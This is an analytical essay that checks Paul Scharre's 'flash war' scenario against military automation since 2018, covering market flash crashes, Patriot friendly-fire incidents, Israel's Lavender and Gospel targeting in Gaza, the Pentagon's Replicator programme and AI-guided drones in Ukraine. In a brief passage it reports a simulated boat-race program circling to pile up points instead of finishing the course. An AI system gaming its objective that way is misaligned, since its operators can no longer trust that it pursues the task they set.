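# Paul Scharre's flash war scenario, checked against military AI since 2018

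## What the scenario claims and what would count for or against it

In a flash war, opposing automated systems interact in ways that escalate the fighting faster than people can understand or stop it. The name comes from "flash crash", a sudden market collapse driven in part by trading algorithms reacting to one another. The idea is part of a wider argument about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

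Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and a former Army Ranger who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to TIME, he led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and since 2013 he has worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He set out the scenario in 2018, at length in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, and briefly that September in a Foreign Policy article, *A Million Mistakes a Second*.

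### The mechanism

Scharre laid some of the groundwork in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 CNAS report that sorts machines by what the operator can do when something goes wrong. A semi-autonomous machine stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised one carries on unless somebody halts it. The operator of a fully autonomous one cannot watch it and intervene in time. A human-supervised autonomous weapon, such as a warship's missile defence in automatic mode, is one that its operator watches in real time and can stop.

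Scharre used the classification to reason about how much harm a failing system can do, which depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. A person watching the system helps only if they notice the fault, work out what it is and act. With nobody watching, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until its ammunition ran out, and because weapons of one type share their software, a whole fleet could fail in the same way at once. Scharre called this mass fratricide. The 2016 report also mentions unintended escalation, but it is mostly about one side's weapons malfunctioning.

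The 2018 texts add an opponent. The argument is that reacting first is an advantage, which gives every military a reason to automate, and once one side does, its rivals have to match it. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide badly but faster, a question Scharre has repeated ever since. In this account, people drop out of the decision, though nobody wants to remove them, because waiting for their approval takes time that the other side no longer spends.

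At that point two automated forces face each other, and neither side's engineers have been able to test their system against the other's. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, gave Scharre an example for the book in which India and Pakistan each patrol their border with autonomous systems. Both sides' systems have some permission to escalate in self-defence and are linked to further systems behind them. Roff worried much more about those links than about a single robot.

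*Army of None* describes a real dispute that shows how little it would take to start a flash war. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent up a fighter and then announced that it would shoot down any drone entering its territory. China answered that it would treat such an attack as an act of war and strike back. Each threat makes sense as deterrence, but if both were written into software, a drone entering the disputed area would trigger a shootdown and then a counterstrike, with no pause for people to intervene.

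Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre's remaining point, made in *Foreign Policy*, is that battlefields have no equivalent.

### What the markets show

Finance supplies most of the evidence that interacting algorithms can get out of control, though one of Scharre's two main cases, Knight Capital, involves hardly any interaction. Knight was a trading firm that carried out 17 per cent of all trades on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ. One morning in 2012 it switched on a new system that split large orders into small ones. The system failed to register that the small trades had gone through, so it placed them again and again, more than a thousand a second, buying high and selling low. The developers had built no off switch. By the time Knight's engineers halted the program 45 minutes later, it had made 4 million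 trades and lost $460 million, more than the firm's $365 million in assets. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, which illustrates the 2016 argument about delay, because Knight would have survived if someone had been able to stop the program after the first minute.

Scharre compares Knight to a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 to a forest fire. That afternoon, when investors were already nervous about European debt, the fund manager Waddell & Reed used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm's only rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in microseconds, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. The reselling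 raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In one 14-second stretch the traders' programs passed 27,000 contracts back and forth. A sale that would normally have taken hours took 20 minutes, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value before a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then recovered. Researchers have never agreed on a single cause, and a London trader later admitted manipulating the same market that day.

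The book's clearest illustration is a much lower-stakes case, in which two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same biology text. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times. Together, the two rules raised the price by about 27 per cent each round, which would take a book from $135 to more than $23 million in about seven weeks. The actual price peaked above $23 million before somebody noticed. Neither rule is faulty by itself. The price kept rising because the product of the two factors was greater than one. If the more expensive seller had charged only 0.1 per cent more than its rival, the price would have fallen.

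For a flash war to happen, each side would have to respond a little more strongly than it was provoked, and the rounds would have to come faster than anyone could step in. The booksellers' programs did over-respond, but only once a day, which left time for people to step in.

After 2010 US regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than fifteen seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 exchanges triggered more than 1,200 of these halts. Runaway episodes are evidently routine in automated markets, and good circuit breakers make them survivable even when nobody understands them at the time. But circuit breakers work because every trade passes through an exchange, and the exchange answers to a regulator that can bind all competitors at once. Scharre (2021) himself notes in *Debunking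 the AI Arms Race Theory* that states have no such authority above them, so any restraint would have to come from the states. Exchanges also cancelled tens of thousands of trades after the flash crash, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

### The Patriot cases

Scharre's military precedent is the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had seconds to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Scharre's reading in *Army of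 None* is that the jet happened to be in the view of an interceptor's seeker, and to fit what the seeker was looking for, during the short time it was active.

The 2003 Patriot accidents are good evidence that supervision can fail even when a supervisor is present. One crew trusted a wrong answer, and the other did not understand what its order would set off. The accidents are much weaker evidence for a flash war, because no enemy machine was reacting to the Patriots and each accident ended with the loss of a single aircraft. They did not test Scharre's claim that the same kind of accident could spread if it happened among networked weapons facing an opponent's network.

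### Does war move fast enough?

The main objection appears in *Army of None* itself. Scharre put the market comparison to Bradford Tousley, who ran the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tousley called it a "great analogy" for the trouble with automated weapons and agreed that the military has no "time out". He still wasn't worried about a flash war, because ships, aircraft and missiles have to travel, while a trade happens inside one exchange and is complete almost as soon as a computer orders it. Even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, which gives somebody time to pick up a telephone.

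Politics adds a further delay to the physical one. After machines clash at a border, leaders still decide whether to go to war, and they can decline. The record in Scharre's own book mostly supports the objectors on this point. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey had all shot down intruding drones without a wider conflict following. Scharre explains that nobody disputed whose airspace it was, and that places like the Senkakus would be different, which may be right but is conjecture. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the US defence research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process within which militaries use force, and judges the real risk from those fears to be low. However, it measures that risk in civilian casualties and friendly fire, and largely leaves aside escalation between states.

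The best reply is narrower than the rhetoric of 2018. Some fighting already happens too fast for people. Navies have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s because incoming missiles leave crews no time to approve each shot, and Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a bad event can take milliseconds. Missile flight time also offers less protection than it seems to. Software can shrink the interval between a provocation and a launch to almost nothing, and many missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so a twenty-minute flight gives the defender time to shoot back but comes too late for the attacker to reconsider.

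The objection therefore rules out a war fought and finished in milliseconds, at least outside computer networks, but not an opening exchange of some hours in which leaders on both sides are always a step behind events. Scharre's later estimates are on a similar scale. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that machines would not remove the limits on moving physical objects. He said a missile exchange might take several hours, perhaps ten, and a ground invasion would take at least days.

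### How the account changed

Scharre's next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is mainly about competition between the United States and China over data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. In it, he also criticises the Pentagon for adopting new technology too slowly. Siddarth's review, *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), described the book as a programme for securing an American lead, with an easier path into the military for start-ups. Scharre had earlier warned about an arms race in speed, so this looks like a change of position.

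Scharre's 2021 article treats the pace of battle and the pace of fielding weapons as separate dangers. It argues that the fear of falling behind leads militaries to skip tests when fielding weapons, a "race to the bottom" on safety. His evidence comes from two aircraft programmes. Under schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later brought down an aircraft and killed 19 people. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, although the whole programme took 25 years to reach deployment. A bureaucracy can evidently be slow overall and still reckless at one stage, so it is consistent to want it to move faster and also to finish its tests.

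*Four Battlegrounds* adds evidence of how AI fails. *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile of Scharre from his old university, WashU, retells some of it. Engineers spent a week training a sensor to recognise Marines, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two did so by somersaulting for 300 yards, and another two by creeping up under a cardboard box. In a simulated boat race, a program circled through one gate to pile up points instead of finishing the course. Scharre told the magazine that countries could well end up deploying "quite dangerous AI weapons". The sensor failed when people moved in ways its training had not covered, while the boat-race program found a way to score that its designers had not intended. Either fault in a weapon makes a first mistake more likely, but these examples don't show whether an opponent's software would then amplify it.

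Scharre's scenario later became larger in scale and slower to develop. *Hyperwar* (2023), an excerpt from the book, takes up the Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui's idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for the human brain and people must give most decisions to machines. Scharre expected militaries to reach that point, if at all, by handing over a few more decisions each year. He called large-scale swarming, with thousands of machines coordinating their own movements, "likely decades away, if at all", and thought a loss of human control over warfare unlikely in the near or even the middle term.

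By the 2025 interview, Scharre had a rough timetable. Over five to ten years he expected more drones with somewhat more autonomy, and isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms and wider use of autonomous weapons might come in 15 to 20 years, and something like machine-speed war in 30 or 40. In cyberspace, though, he thought attackers and defenders would have to cede control much sooner. In Ukraine, he said, people still flew most drones by remote control. He expected such a long wait largely for institutional reasons. He put the US military five years behind the frontier of AI, "charitably", and maybe ten. He also said that progress in AI kept surprising him, and that some things he had expected by 2040 were already happening. The 30 or 40 years are therefore mostly a guess about how slowly armies change, and a long war could prove it wrong. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council,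 he recalled that the United States had worried about unrestricted submarine warfare after the First World War, then declared it within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Two of these changes are substantive. The 2018 warning had no date, while the later one has a distant, approximate date. Scharre himself now also accepts the physical limits that Tousley raised, which confine truly instantaneous conflict to computer networks. The concern about rushed fielding adds a way for the first accident to happen but doesn't change the rest of the mechanism. The turn towards China is a change of emphasis, as is his lower ranking of the whole subject. He told the Carnegie Council that the safety of the most capable AI systems worried him more than autonomous weapons did, and by 2025 he was calling biological weapons the scarier prospect. He had not withdrawn the flash war warning, and in the same interview he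 repeated Work's question, the comparison with flash crashes and the lack of any way to call a timeout. He conceded, however, that history offers no real examples of accidental wars, and that an incident between drones would probably not start one unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

### Four conditions

The scenario can be divided into four conditions to check against events, and a flash war needs all four at once. Two terms help mark their boundaries. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to people, who approve or reject them.

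| Condition | What would meet it | What would fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure for speed | A military automates a decision, or cuts the time people get for it, because an opponent acts faster | Automation to save labour, to get round jamming or to sort more data |
| Delegation of targeting | Forces routinely attack with autonomous weapons, beyond the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles | Terminal guidance; decision support whose users really weigh the proposals |
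| Runaway interaction | Opposing automated systems react to each other and carry the fighting further than either side's commanders intended | An accident inside one force; a very fast attack that people planned |
| Lack of a brake | No person, device or agreement can halt such an exchange in time | Operators who can cut it off; a pause that both sides keep; delays long enough for leaders to act |

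The claim about pressure for speed concerns motives, so a military's purchase of an automated system is, on its own, little evidence for or against it. It can also be unclear whether a decision has been delegated. A person who approves a machine's proposals in a few seconds each, without the means to question them, formally makes the decision but may add nothing to it. Such a case belongs somewhere between the two right-hand columns.

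Only the third condition distinguishes a flash war from ordinary automated killing, and it will be the hardest to observe because both sides would have reasons to hide what their systems did. The brake can be examined earlier, by checking which devices and agreements exist. An off switch on one side is not enough, because a commander who used it would shut down his own defences while the enemy's weapons kept firing.

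An autonomous strike should count as a flash war only if an opposing system responds and the two systems' reactions keep escalating the exchange. The two Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 don't meet that standard. A weapon that picks its own target and kills the wrong people is a grave matter and provides evidence about delegation, but without that escalation it doesn't test the distinctive part of Scharre's warning.

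The opposite mistake is to treat an undated forecast as refuted because it has not yet come true. Eight quiet years would count heavily against a prediction of a flash war by 2026, but Scharre made no such prediction. Evidence could still count against his forecast before the 2060s. If militaries under real pressure kept people in the decision and lost nothing by it, the first step of his argument would be weaker. If autonomous weapons spread through armies much sooner than the 15 or 20 years he allowed in 2025, his timetable would be wrong and his original warning more urgent.

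## Whether the pressure for speed is pushing people out: Gaza and Replicator

Scharre argues that people drop out of decisions because an opponent's machines act too fast for them. Two cases since 2018 seem to show this pressure. In Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, intelligence officers reportedly approved machine-generated targets within seconds. Six weeks before that attack, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter China. In both cases, though, the people in charge mostly wanted greater numbers, whether of targets or of drones.

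### How the Gospel and Lavender produce targets

The Gospel proposes structures to bomb, and Lavender proposes people. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's lists reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. An intelligence analyst vets the proposals, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. A former military leader quoted in the NZ Herald said image recognition could search years of satellite footage for signs of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel, and do a week's work in 30 minutes.

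Much more is public about Lavender, mostly because of one investigation. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported what six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

By their account, the process starts with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Developers gave the program records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it picked out features those members shared. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched those features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a rating in a system like this, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

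Human Rights Watch believes that the method is positive unlabeled learning, in which a program is trained on some confirmed examples of what it is meant to find and on many people whom nobody has classified. The training data has no matching set of confirmed civilians, so the program has little basis for distinguishing a militant who keeps changing phones from a displaced person who does the same.

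Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target. An officer then checked each name, and the approved names went into tracking software. One program, Where's Daddy?, followed people through their phones and alerted an officer when a target seemed to have come home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The military used unguided bombs against junior militants to save its expensive bombs, and in the early weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Officers did not always confirm in real time that the target was still home, so some strikes killed a family when he was not there.

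### Twenty seconds per target

Abraham reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. Around two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was correct for 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, they only had to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One senior officer, identified only as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

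If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure at the peak was probably higher, because the rate came from one sample and the threshold changed. B. said that officers lowered the threshold for attacks on days with too few targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. He described the most common mistake as a militant's son or brother using his phone, which checking that a target was male could not catch.

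At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. That is very little human judgement for a list of that size. People also had to assess the expected civilian deaths before a strike, but Abraham's sources said that officers applied fixed limits without weighing each case.

### The denial, and what later reporting adds

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that IDF rules require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to assess each strike individually.

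The first part of the denial is hard to believe. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch takes to be Lavender or a closely related system. The second part may well describe the rules accurately, but that would not show whether officers followed them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

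The testimony has limits too. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used them.

Later work has added more about the killing than about the software. A 2025 investigation used an Israeli military-intelligence database to examine how many of the dead were civilians. The military confirmed that the database existed but disputed the figures, Common Dreams reported. In September 2026, Abraham and Szor's *‘NAZA’* introduced their documentary of that name, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The larger number of witnesses strengthens the evidence, but Abraham had already published some of their testimony,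 so the film is only partly independent confirmation of his 2024 report. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presented the opposing case in an interview about how the military uses AI to estimate and reduce civilian harm. Woodcock and Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue from their own analysis that Lavender violates the laws of war.

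One officer's testimony in the film complicates the idea that machines displaced people. He said that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway, explaining that "the objective is to destroy". He knew far more than he could have learned from a 20-second check, and it is not clear that more time would have changed his decision. People also made the most important choices, which were to treat every junior member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, to accept so many civilian deaths and to lower the threshold when targets ran short.

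### Who was in a hurry?

Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), which openly argues that Israel committed genocide, gives the clearest account of where the pressure came from. It cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that, about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army had struck 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, at least roughly three times the 2014 pace.

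B., who was lower in the chain of command, gave the same account. He said superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. Another officer said there was no time in war to investigate each one. RUSI concluded that Israel's use of AI was "more about speed than accuracy", which is fair if speed means output per day, but Scharre's first condition concerns speed relative to an opponent. Hamas had no comparable system for generating targets, and nothing in the officers' testimony suggests that they reduced their checks because Hamas was deciding faster.

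The need for speed explains the automatic alert when a man comes home, because militants move around and a slow decision loses the target. It does not explain the 20 seconds, because officers could have examined the evidence against him days earlier. If a hundred analysts had split the 37,000 names and spent 20 minutes on each, they would have finished in about three working weeks. Even 20 minutes might be too short for a decision to kill someone, but the army could have applied much more judgement by assigning more people or accepting fewer strikes.

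Gaza therefore supports the narrower claim that human approval can become nominal when there are many proposals and superiors want them approved. Human Rights Watch is right that the systems are not autonomous weapons, since people decide whether to attack and carry out the attack separately. The case is more relevant to the delegation of targeting than to pressure for speed, and even there, human involvement falls between real judgement and none.

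### A flash war in which people approve everything

Nominal approval matters to Scharre's scenario because a flash war may not need autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley, argue this in *The Machine Beneath*, published in November 2018 in PRISM, a US military journal. They imagine a war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024, and credit the UN Institute for Disarmament Research with using the term "flash war" in 2017, a year before Scharre's book.

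In their story, each country has a decision-support system that reads intelligence and recommends moves to its leaders. The American one is EARS and the Chinese one is AMAS. Neither can authorise lethal force, but China has connected AMAS directly to logistics, cyber, space and energy systems, so its assessments automatically raise those systems' readiness. The United States has fielded EARS before finishing its tests.

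At 4.35 a.m. a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with and sinks a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons equipment. An American carrier group happens to enter the area ten minutes later. By 4.47 EARS is reporting Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and a surge of power at weapon sites. Some of this activity is automatic preparation that AMAS controls. American commanders start conferring, and at 5.05 AMAS alerts China's leaders to the extra message traffic. EARS recommends a show of force to deter an attack, and American leaders order one at 5.15. AMAS interprets the order as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first. China's leaders agree at 5.20. Seven seconds later EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6.24 both sides have stopped fighting and millions of people are dead.

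This has the same structure as the Amazon booksellers' pricing loop, except that a person approves each lethal step. Each system treats the other side's precautions as evidence of an attack, and its recommendations produce more such evidence. Leaders have minutes for some decisions, much longer than 20 seconds, but no independent way to find out why the other side is moving. Human approval would not stop the escalation if the person giving it relied on the same systems to understand the situation.

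It is still fiction, and the authors chose the coincidences. They anticipate the objection that leaders would never hand such decisions to software, and reply that people judge rare disasters badly and take greater risks under time pressure. Their examples of misplaced trust include driverless cars, social media feeds and trading programs, none of which is much like a nuclear decision. Gaza offers better evidence that soldiers can come to treat a recommendation as an order. But officers there repeatedly approved attacks, thousands in all, on people who could barely hit back, whereas a president would face one decision and the prospect of retaliation. Their habits show that the failure is possible, but are weak evidence of how likely it is among national leaders.

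### What Replicator delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes Hicks giving China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces" as the reason. Officials also cited Ukraine, which by some estimates was using up to 10,000 cheap uncrewed systems a month.

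The stated problem was therefore quantity. Spreading combat power over many cheap machines would make it harder for China to destroy and force China to use expensive interceptors against them. Speed mattered as a deadline for procurement. The closest match to Scharre's concern is software bought in the second round of purchases to let drones work together and, in one official's words, "respond to a very dynamic environment". Such software could eventually take over decisions that people are too slow to make, but it could equally just let one operator control more drones.

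By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said that thousands more were on contract and still being built when he left that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified. The Washington Times (2025) reported that supporters nevertheless counted the programme a success because it had changed how the Pentagon buys such technology. That change was one of the programme's aims, but it is much harder to verify than the number of drones fielded.

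The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by the radio station WJBC, blamed software failures, unreliable hardware, manufacturing delays and trouble getting different companies' drones to work together. Some of the systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone the Pentagon bought widely, cost about $100,000 and struggled against electronic warfare. Choosing unfinished weapons to meet a deadline fits Scharre's 2021 warning about rushed deployment. The late deliveries fit his later view that military institutions would delay machine-speed war for decades.

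Other bodies have since taken over Replicator's work. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved the resources of Replicator 2, a second phase for shooting down small drones, into a new Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. But the Pentagon told The Washington Times in November 2025 that the entire portfolio had gone to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. The two statements conflict over the counter-drone work, unless the Pentagon meant only the first phase. The Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’* describes the group as focusing on larger attack drones, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, covers smaller ones.

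Replicator cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to Puresource News, a minor outlet. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget, and the rest depended on a separate spending bill. Even a fraction of the money would buy far more drones than Replicator did. The Congressional Research Service has asked Congress to consider how many people the military would need to operate more drones. If the military needs more people than it has, the shortage of operators will push it towards autonomy whether or not an enemy is faster.

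### What US policy requires of people

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2012 version, quoted by Price and colleagues, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and the January 2023 revision kept that standard. What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the directive among the documents that set out the Pentagon's principles, and asked whether Replicator would comply with them.

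Under this policy, a commander could deploy a weapon that picks its own targets, provided that people had used enough judgement in designing and deploying it. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a system that just makes recommendations, like the imaginary EARS. Price and colleagues wanted to extend it to strategic advice and to add guidance for systems likely to interact with other autonomous systems. The second proposal addresses the central problem of a flash war, because officials who approve each weapon separately learn little about how two sides' weapons will interact.

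### A race for speed or a race for numbers?

Neither case meets the first condition. Israel cut the time for human review because its own leaders demanded more strikes. With Replicator, the Pentagon was responding to the size of a rival's forces, not their speed, and the public record does not show that the program took any particular decision away from people.

Even without a race for speed, the number of decisions can push people out, because a few officers or drone operators cannot give thousands of them much attention. A military can fix that shortage of attention by adding staff or doing less, but more analysts would not give it more time to respond to a missile that is 73 seconds away. A race for numbers therefore leaves governments with more choice than Scharre's argument allows, although Israel's conduct in Gaza suggests that they may not use it. Such a race also fills arsenals with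 the networked machines that a later race for speed would need.

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 is a better place than Gaza to look for the pressure Scharre describes, because Iran could fire missiles back and set a pace of its own. As in Gaza, a high count of AI-assisted strikes would not be enough to show that pressure. The evidence would have to link hurried or automated decisions to the enemy's pace. Without such evidence, pressure for speed remains well supported in missile defence, where it is decades old, but mostly a forecast in the choice of whom to attack.

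## Whether weapons now choose their own targets: Ukraine

Scharre's second condition is that armed forces routinely attack with weapons that pick their own targets. Ukraine is the best place to test this, because both armies launch huge numbers of drones and each can take apart the other's. By the summer of 2026, Russia was very probably using some drones that picked their own targets, but people still picked the targets for most drones on both sides.

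### Who picks the target

The typical weapon of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends video to its pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. If jamming cuts the link, the drone usually crashes.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies most of the way and marks a target on the video. Software then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. The software need not recognise what it is following. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a basic version on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane. This version tracks a moving patch that contrasts with the background.

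Among drones, only those that find their own targets are autonomous weapons. Such a drone needs a program trained on thousands of images to recognise categories such as trucks or fuel tanks. People send the drone to an area, and it attacks something there that matches one of those categories.

| Type of drone | What picks the target | What steers at the end | What jamming can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
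| Radio-controlled | Pilot | Pilot | Cut the link at any point |
| Fibre-optic | Pilot | Pilot, through a cable | Nothing to the link |
| Preprogrammed | Planner, who enters coordinates | Autopilot | Disrupt satellite navigation |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Cut the link before the pilot marks a target |
| Self-targeting | Software, within limits that people set | Software | Little, if the drone navigates by camera |

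### The spread of terminal guidance

In 2024 terminal guidance was rare. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones that year, but only about 10,000, or half of one per cent, definitely had it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, thought the real total might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted the software on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Her study found that the software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit could expect to use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews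 with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who had products to sell, and the study adds that precision was "not very high".

That estimate described an ambition. Later evidence shows that AI spread rapidly among drones, but it doesn't give a percentage. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. A year later Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reported that terminal guidance had spread widely among Ukraine's FPV drones from 2025 and then, in 2026, to the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. According to the April 2026 study, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

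*Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, seems to contradict Axe. Kramer wrote that AI in Ukraine's weapons was "still in its infancy" and helped mostly with recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank that a pilot might miss. The profile appeared in May, two months before Axe's article, but the accounts probably differ more because the writers had different capabilities in mind than because of timing. Software that holds a course to a marked truck had become common, but it was still uncommon for software to decide which truck to attack.

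Terminal guidance does not meet the second condition, however common it becomes, because the pilot still picks the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in about 4 to 36 seconds. Someone may walk into the camera's view in that time, and a pilot who has lost the link can't turn the drone away.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose the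 exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, before reaching its target.

There is good evidence that no pilot was involved. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation with some added detail, reports that the drones sent against the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. But a drone preprogrammed to fly to fixed coordinates could also fit this description, so these facts do not show that the drone chose its target.

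Investigators also found in the drones an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code on it seems better proof, because a drone could use such a computer only to navigate, by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Ukrainian officials said they could read both the terrain images and the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks, because the Russians had not encrypted the module.

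The Times saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The public account of what the code contained comes from Ukrainian officials, who belong to one side in the war. But three days before the strike, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) carried a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, so the officials did not invent the story to explain the deaths.

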